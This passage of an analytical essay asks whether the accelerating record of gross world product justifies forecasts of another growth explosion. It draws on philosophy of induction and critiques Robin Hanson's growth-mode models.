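# Can a short record of past growth justify a forecast when its cause is unknown?

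## The record of world growth and the question it raises

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world's people produce in a year. It has grown, with interruptions, for at least twelve thousand years, and its growth has sped up. GWP took thousands of years to double in the Stone Age and now takes about twenty. Economists have several explanations for the speed-up but do not agree on which is right. Some writers still extend the pattern and forecast another large acceleration, possibly within this century. Extending a pattern in past data beyond the period the data cover is called extrapolation.

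### Where the figures come from

GWP is gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, added up over all countries. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, breaks it into two factors:

GWP = number of people × average income per person

World output doubles if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same. Both have risen.

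Figures for recent decades are based on national accounts, the official tallies of what each country produces. Statisticians then correct for inflation and for differences in the cost of living, since the same haircut costs far less in a poor country than in a rich one. World Bank data with both corrections begin only in 1990. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* extends the series further back by applying earlier growth rates from the Maddison Project Database, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, to the World Bank's 1990 level. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark prices. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares three sets of these prices and the biases each introduces.

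Rome took censuses, but nobody tried to estimate a nation's income systematically until at least the 17th century, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*. For earlier periods, economists multiply an estimate of population by an income close to subsistence, the least that people can live on. The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus. While most people lived near subsistence, a better plough or a new crop mainly increased the population and hardly raised incomes, so population is a fair proxy for productive power. The economist Robin Hanson relies on this argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), but adds that it has weakened in the last century or so, as wealth has grown faster than population.

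Recent debate mostly relies on the series for gross world product in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The first entry, for 10,000 BCE, is $1.6 billion, which is about 4 million people times $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence in 1990 dollars. The last entry, for 2019, is 7.62 billion people times $9,663, or $73.6 trillion, which is 46,000 times as much.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), takes population before 1500 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income from Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000, and 1500 onward. For earlier income, Roodman assumes a slow rise in step with population, from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $404 in 5000 BCE and $467 in the year 1.

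Other conventions give different estimates of past output. The first series to reach back a million years came from J. Bradford De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* De Long noticed that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and used that relation to estimate ancient incomes from population growth. De Long also judged that three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and so credited the period since then with an extra fourfold rise in output. Output in 10,000 BCE comes to $0.37 billion with that adjustment and $1.38 billion without it. Roodman drops both steps. The income relation comes from an era when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, and it may not hold for the era when those conditions prevailed.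 The adjustment for new goods covers only the period since 1800, though goods also improved before then.

In all these series, growth before 1700 is mostly population growth. In Roodman's figures, population multiplied about 150 times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, while income per person multiplied only 1.6 times. From 1700 to 2019, population multiplied 13 times and income per person 15 times. A forecast extrapolated from twelve thousand years of economic growth therefore relies mainly on population estimates for all but the last three centuries, and the early estimates are mostly educated guesses.

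### Growth rates and the shapes of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year, so an economy that goes from $100 to $103 in a year has a growth rate of 3%. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if the rate holds. It is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, which gives about 20 years at 3.5%, 70 years at 1%, and 700 years at 0.1%.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is fixed. If the doubling time is 20 years, $100 becomes $200 after one doubling, $400 after 40 years and $3,200 after a century. On ordinary graph paper the curve appears to take off suddenly, and people often misread this as acceleration. The dollars added each year do rise, but the percentage stays the same. A logarithmic scale prevents this misreading by giving equal space to equal multiplications, so $1 billion, $10 billion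 and $100 billion are evenly spaced and exponential growth becomes a straight line.

A line that bends upward on that scale means superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose an economy grows at 1% a year for a century, 2% for the next and 3% for the one after. It multiplies by 2.7 in the first century, 7 in the second and 19 in the third. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) plots world population and world GDP since the year 0 on that scale, and both curve strongly upward.

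Hyperbolic growth is a particular and more extreme kind of superexponential growth. Its growth rate rises with a power of the quantity's own size:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size feeds back on growth. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is 200 years, when the curve reaches infinity. A smaller positive B only delays that date. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the total is roughly 341 years. No real economy can become infinite, so a forecaster who uses a hyperbolic curve has to assume that it will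 fail at some point before its end date, and can't tell from the curve when that will be.

The S-shaped logistic curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first and then levels off. Take a quantity that starts at 10, has a ceiling of 1,000, and would double every decade without the ceiling. At ten-year intervals, its values are 10, 20, 39, 75 and 139. Exponential growth would give 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. If the measurements were even slightly rough, nobody could tell the two apart for the first thirty years. After a century, the logistic quantity is 912 and the exponential one is 10,240.

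### The record in outline

The growth rates and doubling times below follow from Roodman's figures, with GWP in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Period | GWP, start to end | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 to 78 | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
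| 1500–1700 | 274 to 397 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 397 to 741 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.8% | 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |

Population growth sped up in a similar way. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) puts typical population growth at about zero for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% a year for farming peoples and 1% a year since the industrial revolution.

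The speed-up over the whole span is enormous, and no plausible error in the early figures would remove it, but it is not steady. Output grew more slowly in the first thousand years CE than in the five thousand years before. It slowed again between 1913 and 1950, through two world wars and the Depression. The fastest doubling in the table came between 1950 and 1973, and growth has not returned to that pace. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Roodman notes that it has since fallen by half. The International Monetary Fund forecasts output growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), which would double output in about 23 years. Someone who had only the figures since 1950 would see growth drop after 1973 and partly recover after 2000, and would have little reason to suspect a speed-up lasting thousands of years.

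People have drawn different conclusions from this record. Roodman thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, "some sort of economic explosion" will happen again, most plausibly through artificial intelligence. Hanson divides history into a few long modes of exponential growth and suggests that the next century may bring a new mode with a doubling time of weeks. A more conventional forecaster starts from the last two centuries in the richest countries, where growth per person has been very steady (about 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820), and expects the world economy to settle at 2.5% growth a year or less.

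The disagreement stems from a dispute about causes. In one account, a feedback loop runs through all of history, in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people. In the main rival account, farming and industry were separate breaks, each with its own dynamics, so the growth of farming societies did not determine the pace of industrial growth. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares the two in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* and finds the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the feedback loop. Good figures for the distant past might distinguish a gradual rise from a few sudden steps, but historians don't have them.

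### What the question is

A causal mechanism here means an explanation of what produces a pattern, detailed enough to identify the conditions under which the pattern would stop. For example, if the water in a kettle warms by ten degrees a minute, someone who understands how water responds to heat knows that the rise will end at 100 degrees. The thermometer readings up to 90 degrees show only a steady rise, so a person who had nothing else could not predict where it would end.

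Forecasters of world growth are closer to the second position. They have candidate mechanisms, some well developed, but they don't agree on which one produced the record, and the mechanisms differ in what would end the acceleration or restart it. This raises the question of whether the pattern alone can support a forecast when its cause is unknown. The answer may depend on how specific the forecast is. A few thousand years of accelerating growth might be enough reason to take another acceleration seriously, without being a reason to name a decade for it or to say how fast output would then double.

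Whether the forecast will come true is a separate question from whether it is justified. From 1950 to 1973, world output doubled about every 14 years, so a forecaster in 1973 could expect the next doubling by the late 1980s. It came around 1996. The forecast was wrong, but that alone doesn't make it unreasonable, which depends on what the figures available in 1973 gave people reason to expect. Nor does success show that a forecast was justified. If artificial intelligence makes the world economy explode in the 2030s, extending the curve will have given the right answer, but so would picking the decade at random.

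## Trends, laws and what it takes to justify a forecast

### Four standards for a forecast

A pattern in past data can justify a forecast in at least four senses. It can show that people would be wrong to dismiss an outcome. It can support a best guess, meaning the outcome a forecaster would name if they had to name one. It can support a calibrated probability, which is harder, because a calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts have to come true about 70% of the time. Or it can support action that requires a lot of money, effort or other sacrifice.

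Suppose a river flooded a town's main street in 1890, 1950 and 1980. The gaps are 60 and 30 years, so if the gap halves again, the next flood will come in 1995. In 1981, a resident has ample reason to take another flood seriously, since the river has already reached the street three times, but little reason to pick 1995. If floods come at random and at a constant average rate, there is about a one in three chance that the second of two gaps will be no more than half as long as the first, so the shortening may be due to chance. The record also doesn't give a calibrated probability. A resident who put the chance of a flood by 1995 at 70% would need records from many other rivers with halving gaps to check that figure. A council that moved the whole street because of the halving pattern would be spending a fortune in response to what might be a coincidence.

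Whether to act also depends on the stakes. A 5% chance of a flood may justify buying sandbags, but a 60% chance may not justify moving the street. So we may need little more than a reason not to dismiss the flood to justify a cheap precaution, but we need at least a rough probability to justify an expensive one.

Hanson remarks that it would be foolish to ignore the patterns we see, but anyone planning around an economy that doubles in weeks would also need to know how likely it is.

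### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that a trend alone could ever support an unconditional forecast. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacks the belief that history follows laws of development from which we can predict its course. His main objection is that people who hold this belief mistake trends for laws.

A law covers every case in which certain conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a trend is only a "singular existential statement", a report that something has happened in a particular place over a particular period. The claim that world output has sped up since 10,000 BCE is one example. Popper's illustration, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is a breaking thread. The law is that any thread of a certain structure breaks under more than one pound. The initial conditions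 are that this thread has that structure and that someone has hung two pounds on it. Together they imply that the thread will break. The fact that the thread has held every weight so far implies nothing about whether it will hold the next one.

Popper accepts that some trends have explanations, but argues that even these trends last only while certain initial conditions hold. Marx described a trend for the means of production, such as machines and factories, to accumulate. Popper replies that we should hardly expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and that a population may shrink for reasons outside economics. He argues that we should therefore keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. He accuses believers in historical laws of "a poverty of imagination" because they don't do this.

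Astronomers make unconditional forecasts, such as the date of an eclipse decades ahead. Popper attributes this to the solar system being isolated, stationary and recurrent, which keeps the conditions behind the forecast in place. Human society has none of these properties.

World population illustrates the difference between a trend and a law. About 250 million people were alive two thousand years ago, according to Discover's *Ten Myths of Population*. The population took about 1,650 years to double, then less than 200, then 100, and then 45, reaching 4 billion around 1975. By 2019, 44 years later, it had not doubled again, although the earlier pattern implied that the next doubling would be even faster. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. The trend had depended on the Malthusian link between food and family size, and that link changed as families in one country after another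 grew richer and had fewer children.

This matters for output too, because output growth before 1700 was mostly population growth. Most of the twelve-thousand-year trend depended on a condition that no longer holds. Output may still speed up again, but something else would have to replace population growth. Roodman thinks artificial intelligence might, so he is proposing a new condition for the trend rather than just extending it.

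It is easy to see in hindsight which condition a trend depended on, but Jordan (1963), drawing on Popper in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that a forecaster who knows some of the conditions behind a trend can never be certain of having considered them all. Without knowing them all, the forecaster can't say how long the trend will last.

Popper overstates the case in places. He claims that observing a single unique process cannot help us foresee its future, just as the closest study of one caterpillar would not reveal that it will become a butterfly. Taken literally, this would rule out the very good guess that world output next year will be within a few percent of this year's. History is also less of a single process than Popper suggests. Several regions took up farming independently, and dozens of countries have industrialised, so there are cases to compare. But these are all past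 changes, and none of them is a case of an industrial world moving to faster growth.

Popper also argued that no society can predict its own history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no society can predict scientifically what it will come to know. This is a good argument against forecasting particular inventions, but it is weaker against forecasts of total output, because a forecaster can estimate a total without knowing what will go into it, much as an insurer estimates next year's deaths without knowing who will die.

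There may also be laws of society. Hudelson (1980), as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Popper never shows that such laws cannot exist or that we cannot know them. If the feedback loop between people and ideas works as a law, a growth forecast could rest on that law and initial conditions, as the forecast about the thread does. Popper's criticism would then apply only to people who extend the curve without such a law.

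### Hume, Goodman and a stop in 2050

Laws raise a difficulty too, because people learn them from past cases. Everyone who trusts the law about threads has seen only some threads. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones, a step philosophers call induction. For example, we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread always has. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson sets out Hume's argument that no reasoning can support this step. Logic alone can't, because there is no contradiction in the next loaf being poisonous. Experience can't either, because the obvious argument, that the future will resemble the past as it has before, itself relies on induction.

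Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume. But his argument applies as much to the expectation that bread will nourish us as to forecasts of world output, so it gives no special reason to distrust growth forecasts. A forecaster needs a way to separate good inductions from bad ones, and Hume's argument doesn't provide one. Henderson's example of a bad induction involves a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. Nobody would conclude from that record that the person will be under 40 on the next one.

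The American philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this gap into a puzzle in 1955 by inventing the word "grue", whose definition depends on a date, here the start of 2050. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Under the ordinary rule of induction, if all observed emeralds have a property, then all emeralds have it. Applying the rule to "green" implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, while applying it to "grue" implies that the same emerald will be blue. Neither prediction requires any emerald to change colour. The same evidence and rule therefore lead to conflicting predictions.

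Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2050 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, also considers the objection that grue is an unnatural property, which is plausible but requires an explanation of what makes a property natural. Goodman's own solution was to project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any.

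The same puzzle arises for Hanson's growth modes, which are hunting, farming and industry. Here are two hypotheses:

- World output grows in modes, each faster than the last.
- World output grows in modes, each faster than the last, until 2050, and never speeds up again after that.

Every figure from 10,000 BCE to 2019 fits both hypotheses equally well, and so will every figure up to 2050. Popper tried to do without induction by arguing that scientists make bold guesses and then try to refute them. But as Henderson notes, this gives no reason to prefer one unrefuted guess over another, so it can't help us choose between these two hypotheses before 2050.

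Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but many people expect growth to stop accelerating, and some think it already has. A growth forecaster therefore can't dismiss that hypothesis as a philosopher's trick. Entrenchment helps little here, because people have projected "green" successfully for centuries, whereas "growth mode" is a recent term that nobody has yet used to predict a new mode correctly.

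The philosopher John Foster, whom Henderson quotes, offers a different reason to prefer the first hypothesis. He argues that a law restricted to some period is "more mysterious, inherently more puzzling" than one that holds at all times, and so explains the evidence less well. This argument works well for emeralds but is less convincing for growth modes, because the succession of modes may only be a trend in Popper's sense, and a trend that ends is not mysterious.

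The date 2050 does look arbitrary, but the second hypothesis could end with "until the number of researchers stops growing" instead. It would still fit the past as well as the first, and it might well be the better hypothesis. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know something about what the earlier speed-ups depended on. Similarly, we don't expect the person who has always been under 40 to stay under 40, because we know that people age.

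### Explanations and kinds

Two philosophers have built general accounts of induction that fit this diagnosis. For Gilbert Harman, a good induction is always an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on such inferences gives the example of someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others. They may infer that all elephants are grey, because that would best explain the observations. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the conclusion of an inference the form "Y because X", with no evidence that undermines the whole. In the growth case, Y is the observed sequence of modes. On this view, a forecaster who can't fill in X has nothing to infer from. "The economy grows in modes" can't serve as X, because it only restates the pattern. Henderson describes the same point about a coin that keeps landing heads. A bias in the coin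 would explain the run, but the claim that it always lands heads would not.

Economists can explain the past accelerations in world growth in more than one way, and the explanations lead to different forecasts. If the feedback loop caused them, another acceleration is likely once something strengthens the loop again. If separate breaks caused them, another acceleration requires another break, and the past two may be of little help in predicting when it will come. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that in typical cases nobody can rule out all the rival explanations, and that people then aren't justified in accepting the one they prefer, which seems to be the situation with world growth.

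The philosopher John Norton reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He argues that no general rule makes inductions good. Instead, as Peden (2021) summarises the theory in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, local facts about the subject of each induction justify it. Norton's best-known example compares two arguments of the same form, one about bismuth and one about wax. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, it is safe to conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share a melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, it is not safe to conclude that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

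A growth forecaster then needs to know whether "growth mode" is more like "bismuth" or more like "wax". Hunting, farming and industry may be three instances of one kind of thing, with a common reason why each gave way to something faster, or they may be three different things that look alike on a graph. Output figures can't show which is true, just as a thermometer can't show that bismuth is an element.

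Neither account requires a complete mechanism. Chemists relied on the melting points of elements long before anyone could explain them in terms of atoms, because it was enough to know what kind of substance they had. Knowing what kind of process growth is might similarly be enough to justify a forecast, if economists could agree on that.

Both accounts have gaps. Harman's leaves open how good the best explanation must be, and the best one available may still be bad. Norton's leaves open where the facts that license an induction come from. People learned by induction that elements have fixed melting points, so that induction needs further facts to support it, and so on. Norton thinks this regress ends harmlessly, but the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks it still leads to scepticism. Peden discusses a challenge from Richard Dawid, who describes inductions that seem reasonable although no local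 fact supports them. *The Facts of the Matter*, another reply to Norton, argues that the main disputes about induction depend on standards and aims rather than on facts. This seems right at least for growth forecasts, since a pattern too weak to support a best guess may be strong enough to rule out dismissing the forecast.

Switching from explanations to probabilities doesn't avoid the need for outside knowledge. Suppose the world has changed mode twice, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and sped up both times. How likely is it that the next change of mode will also be a speed-up? Henderson gives a general formula from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which for two possible outcomes is:

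probability = (times it has happened + k) / (number of cases + 2k)

The larger k is, the more slowly the forecaster learns from cases. With k at 1, the formula becomes the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814, and it gives 75%. With k at 0.1 it gives 95%, and with k at 10 it gives 55%. The choice of k largely decides the answer when there are only two cases, and nothing in the record of growth shows which k to use. The choice would matter much less after 100 speed-ups in 100 cases, when the same three values would give 99%, 99.9% and 92%. The formula also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with balls drawn from an urn. Whether this is true of changes of growth mode is a factual question about their causes.

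### Prediction without explanation

People have made excellent predictions without knowing causes. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, with no idea of gravity. This suggests that a stable regularity may be enough for a good forecast, even without an explanation.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, built a defence of induction on regularity alone. He accepted Hume's conclusion that we can't show any particular induction to be even probably right, and looked for a practical reason to rely on induction anyway. Henderson reports that Reichenbach compared someone using induction to a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that if anything can, an operation can. The inductive rule is to take the frequency observed so far as the frequency to expect in future. If 60 of 100 draws from an urn are white, someone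 following the rule expects 60% of future draws to be white. The world may be too disorderly for any frequency to settle down, but if one does, anyone who follows the rule for long enough will get arbitrarily close to it.

Reichenbach's rule is guaranteed to work only if the record is long enough, and many other rules have the same guarantee. One of them subtracts 1/n from the observed frequency after n cases. After a thousand cases it differs from Reichenbach's rule by a tenth of a percentage point, and in the long run the two agree. But if the record is two changes of growth mode, both speed-ups, Reichenbach's rule gives a 100% chance that the next change will also be a speed-up, while the other rule gives 50%. Reichenbach preferred his rule because it was simpler to handle and less risky, which is little reason to believe its answer after two cases.

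The argument also assumes that a wrong forecast does little harm. Reichenbach compared induction to fishing in an unexplored part of the sea, where casting a net is better than being certain to catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this "presumes that there is no cost to trying". A think tank that sketches what a much faster economy might look like loses little if no such economy comes, but if a government borrowed heavily against the extra tax revenue, being wrong would be expensive. Reichenbach's defence may well be enough for the think tank, but the government needs a reason to think the forecast is probably true, which Reichenbach didn't claim to give.

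Statisticians have a more practical version of the same idea. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) separates explanatory modelling, which tests causal theories, from predictive modelling, which forecasts new observations. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook that summarises the distinction, notes that a predictive model can be any method that produces predictions. Shmueli goes further and points out that a false model can predict better than the true one. The reason is in how a model's average squared error breaks down:

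expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the error that no model can predict. Bias is how far the model misses on average, usually because its form is wrong. Variance is how much its predictions would shift if someone fitted it to a different sample. Suppose noise is 5. A model of the correct form might have no bias but a variance of 9, because it has many quantities to estimate from little data, for a total error of 14. A cruder model with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 would have a total error of 10, since the bias is squared before it is added. The crude model tends to predict better when data are few and noisy, as the early figures for world output are. So even an economist who knew the true form of the growth process might forecast better with a simpler curve.

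This is a real argument against insisting on causes, but it only works if the new observations come from the same process as the old ones. If the process changes, the bias measured on past data can't be used to predict future bias. A car insurer with a million policies can check its model every year and adjust it if it stops working. The Babylonians had centuries of eclipses to learn from. A forecaster with only one world and two changes of growth mode has too little repetition to learn whether the process is stable, and would need some knowledge of what drives growth.

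## The argument that it is foolish to ignore a pattern

Hanson uses a model of world output over the last two million years to argue that another acceleration should be taken seriously. Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. The model describes when growth changed and by how much, but doesn't explain why.

### Fitting the modes

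The data are 54 estimates of world output. Hanson took De Long's preferred series and replaced its figures for years before 10,000 BCE with two newer ones drawn from work by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues. These put the world population at about 10,000 in 2 million BCE and about 500,000 around 750,000 BCE.

The simpler of Hanson's two models adds up several economies, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Suppose a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and an industrial economy of size 1 doubles every 15. After a century, industry is about a tenth the size of farming. After 150 years the two are about equal, and after 300 years industry is more than 800 times as large. The total's growth rate therefore stays low for a long time, rises over a few generations, and settles at industry's rate.

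Hanson needed four terms to fit the record this way, because three fit visibly worse. Three of the four match hunting, farming and industry. The other has a doubling time of 58 years and matches no era that historians recognise. Hanson thinks this term appears only because a plain sum can't make the change from farming to industry slow enough.

He therefore tried a second way of combining the modes, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Economists normally use this form to describe how easily one input, such as machinery, can replace another, such as labour. For an old mode x and a new mode y, it is:

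output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, the total is the plain sum of the two modes. The total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When the new mode is ten times the size of the old one, it gets 91% of the weight if a is 1. It gets more than 99% if a is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming, and only 55% if a is 0.094, his estimate for the arrival of industry. He suggests that farming displaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, while farming and industry each made the other more productive.

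These are the results in the May 2000 version of the paper:

| | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed mode | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Projected doubling time of the next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

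World output has never doubled in 6.3 years. In the CES model, the changeover to industry is so slow that it reaches the halfway point only in 2020, so Hanson had to infer industry's own growth rate from a transition still under way. His estimates imply that world growth should have been about 5% a year in 2000 and should be almost 6% now, and that it will not be within 10% of its final rate until the 2230s.

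Growth has not followed that path. It averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019 in Roodman's figures, and adding De Long's allowance for new goods raises that only to 4.4%. The most advanced economies show no sign of a speed-up either. Their income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

### Projecting the next mode

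Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up will come from the same distribution as past speed-ups. In the CES model, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson takes a third ratio from the period before humans, when the brains of the largest-brained animals doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hunting economies grew about 150 times as fast, which gives 2.1 weeks. He calls the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

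The other model gives a much less precise forecast. Its speed-ups are about 150, 270, 15 and 4, and applying them to a 15-year doubling time gives new doubling times from about three weeks to four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but is roughly what a very successful company manages. An economy that doubles every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. The two models fit the past almost equally well, so the record gives hardly any reason to expect one of these outcomes over the other.

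Hanson estimates the date of the next transition in a similar way, by counting how many times output doubled in each mode. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, the sum of exponentials puts its end in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The CES model gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Three of these ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them.

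Hanson revised the paper substantially in October 2000, but the basic estimates seem to have changed little. Saint-Andre (2004), in *Phase Shifts*, summarises the paper as it then stood, with doubling times of 225,000 years, 900 years and about six years. The speed-ups run from 150 to 300 times, compared with about 145 to 245 in May, so the shortest projected doubling time falls from nine days to roughly a week. Hanson's wording changed more and became a good deal less confident. In May he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". In the later text, which Cold Takes quotes, it "could see" such a change, to a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". In the later version's abstract, he adds that the record only "weakly suggests" this.

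### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson also ran a backtest, fitting the models only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the next century with what followed. The sum of exponentials forecast an increase by a factor of 35, and the CES model forecast a factor of 22. The increase in the series was a factor of 37.

A forecast of 35 is impressively close, but it comes from the model that puts the next doubling time anywhere between three weeks and four years. The CES model, which Hanson prefers and which produces the two-week figure, missed by 40%, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, and Hanson concludes that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates. But this is still an estimate of a rate that nobody has observed. Hanson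 also chose the form of both models knowing how the 20th century had gone, which a forecaster in 1900 could not have done.

Even the figure of 37 comes partly from De Long's allowance for new goods. In Roodman's figures, which leave out that allowance, output grew only about half as much over the century.

The bigger limitation is that industry was already well under way in 1900, so the backtest checks how well the models extend an existing mode, while the forecast at issue is about a mode that has not begun. A closer test would be to imagine someone in 1700 who knew only about hunting and farming. Using Hanson's CES estimates, this person would divide farming's 909-year doubling time by 246 and expect output in the next mode to double every 3.7 years. The fastest doubling since then took about 14 years, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of about four, but still much better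 than expecting growth to stay as it was. The predicted date would have been much too late. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and 8.9 doublings of farming, counted from when it became dominant in 4856 BCE, would have put the arrival of industry around the year 3200.

### The passage about fools

Hanson presented the argument to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. After describing the past transitions, he writes, "We would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue," but adds that "it strikes me as pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see." He rejects both confident extrapolation and neglect of the pattern, so quoting either remark alone misrepresents his confidence in the forecast.

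Hanson is less careful with the numbers in the article. He says that past transitions sped up growth by between 60 and 250 times, that the economy now doubles in about 15 years, and that after another such transition it would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. His range is closer to what a starting doubling time of 6.3 years would give. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list and one of the earliest statements of the forecast, gave a range of one month to four years.

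Hanson doesn't set out the argument behind the passage in premises, but it seems to need four:

1. Economic history divides into a few modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate.
2. The transitions between modes resemble one another.
3. Past transitions are among the few guides to what another one would be like.
4. People should not ignore evidence unless they have better evidence.

The conclusion is that people should take another transition seriously and should use the earlier ones to estimate what it would be like.

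### Does history divide into modes?

Hanson's models fit much better than the alternative he compared them with, a simple hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. Historians had divided the past into hunting, farming and industry long before anyone fitted curves to it, so Hanson did not invent the modes to suit his data.

The evidence for the earliest mode is very thin, though. Hanson's hunting era covers more than 99% of the two million years, and it rests on three population figures, the two early ones and the one for 10,000 BCE. These lie close to a single exponential, but Hawks and colleagues claimed only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, which is much weaker than claiming that growth was exponential. The population could have crashed and recovered many times between the estimates, or stayed flat for half a million years, and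 the three figures would look the same.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) divide the record differently. In *Two Phases in World Population Growth*, they find two phases in the last 5,000 years of population growth. In both, growth was at first faster than exponential, as population and technology reinforced each other, and then stopped as it reached the limits of what the Earth could support. Someone who extended that pattern would expect any new acceleration to end in another halt. Roodman doubts that the data can settle such disputes. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he writes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to "hand-wavy verbal debate".

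It is fair to say that growth was very slow under hunting, faster under farming and much faster under industry. But Hanson's projections also require each of these modes to have had a definite growth rate, because he divides one mode's rate by another's.

### Do the transitions resemble one another?

The best evidence that past growth transitions resemble one another is that the three speed-ups are similar in the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model, at about 150, 246 and 144. But the sum-of-exponentials model splits the industrial transition into two parts, with speed-ups of 15 and 4, so the resemblance depends on the model used.

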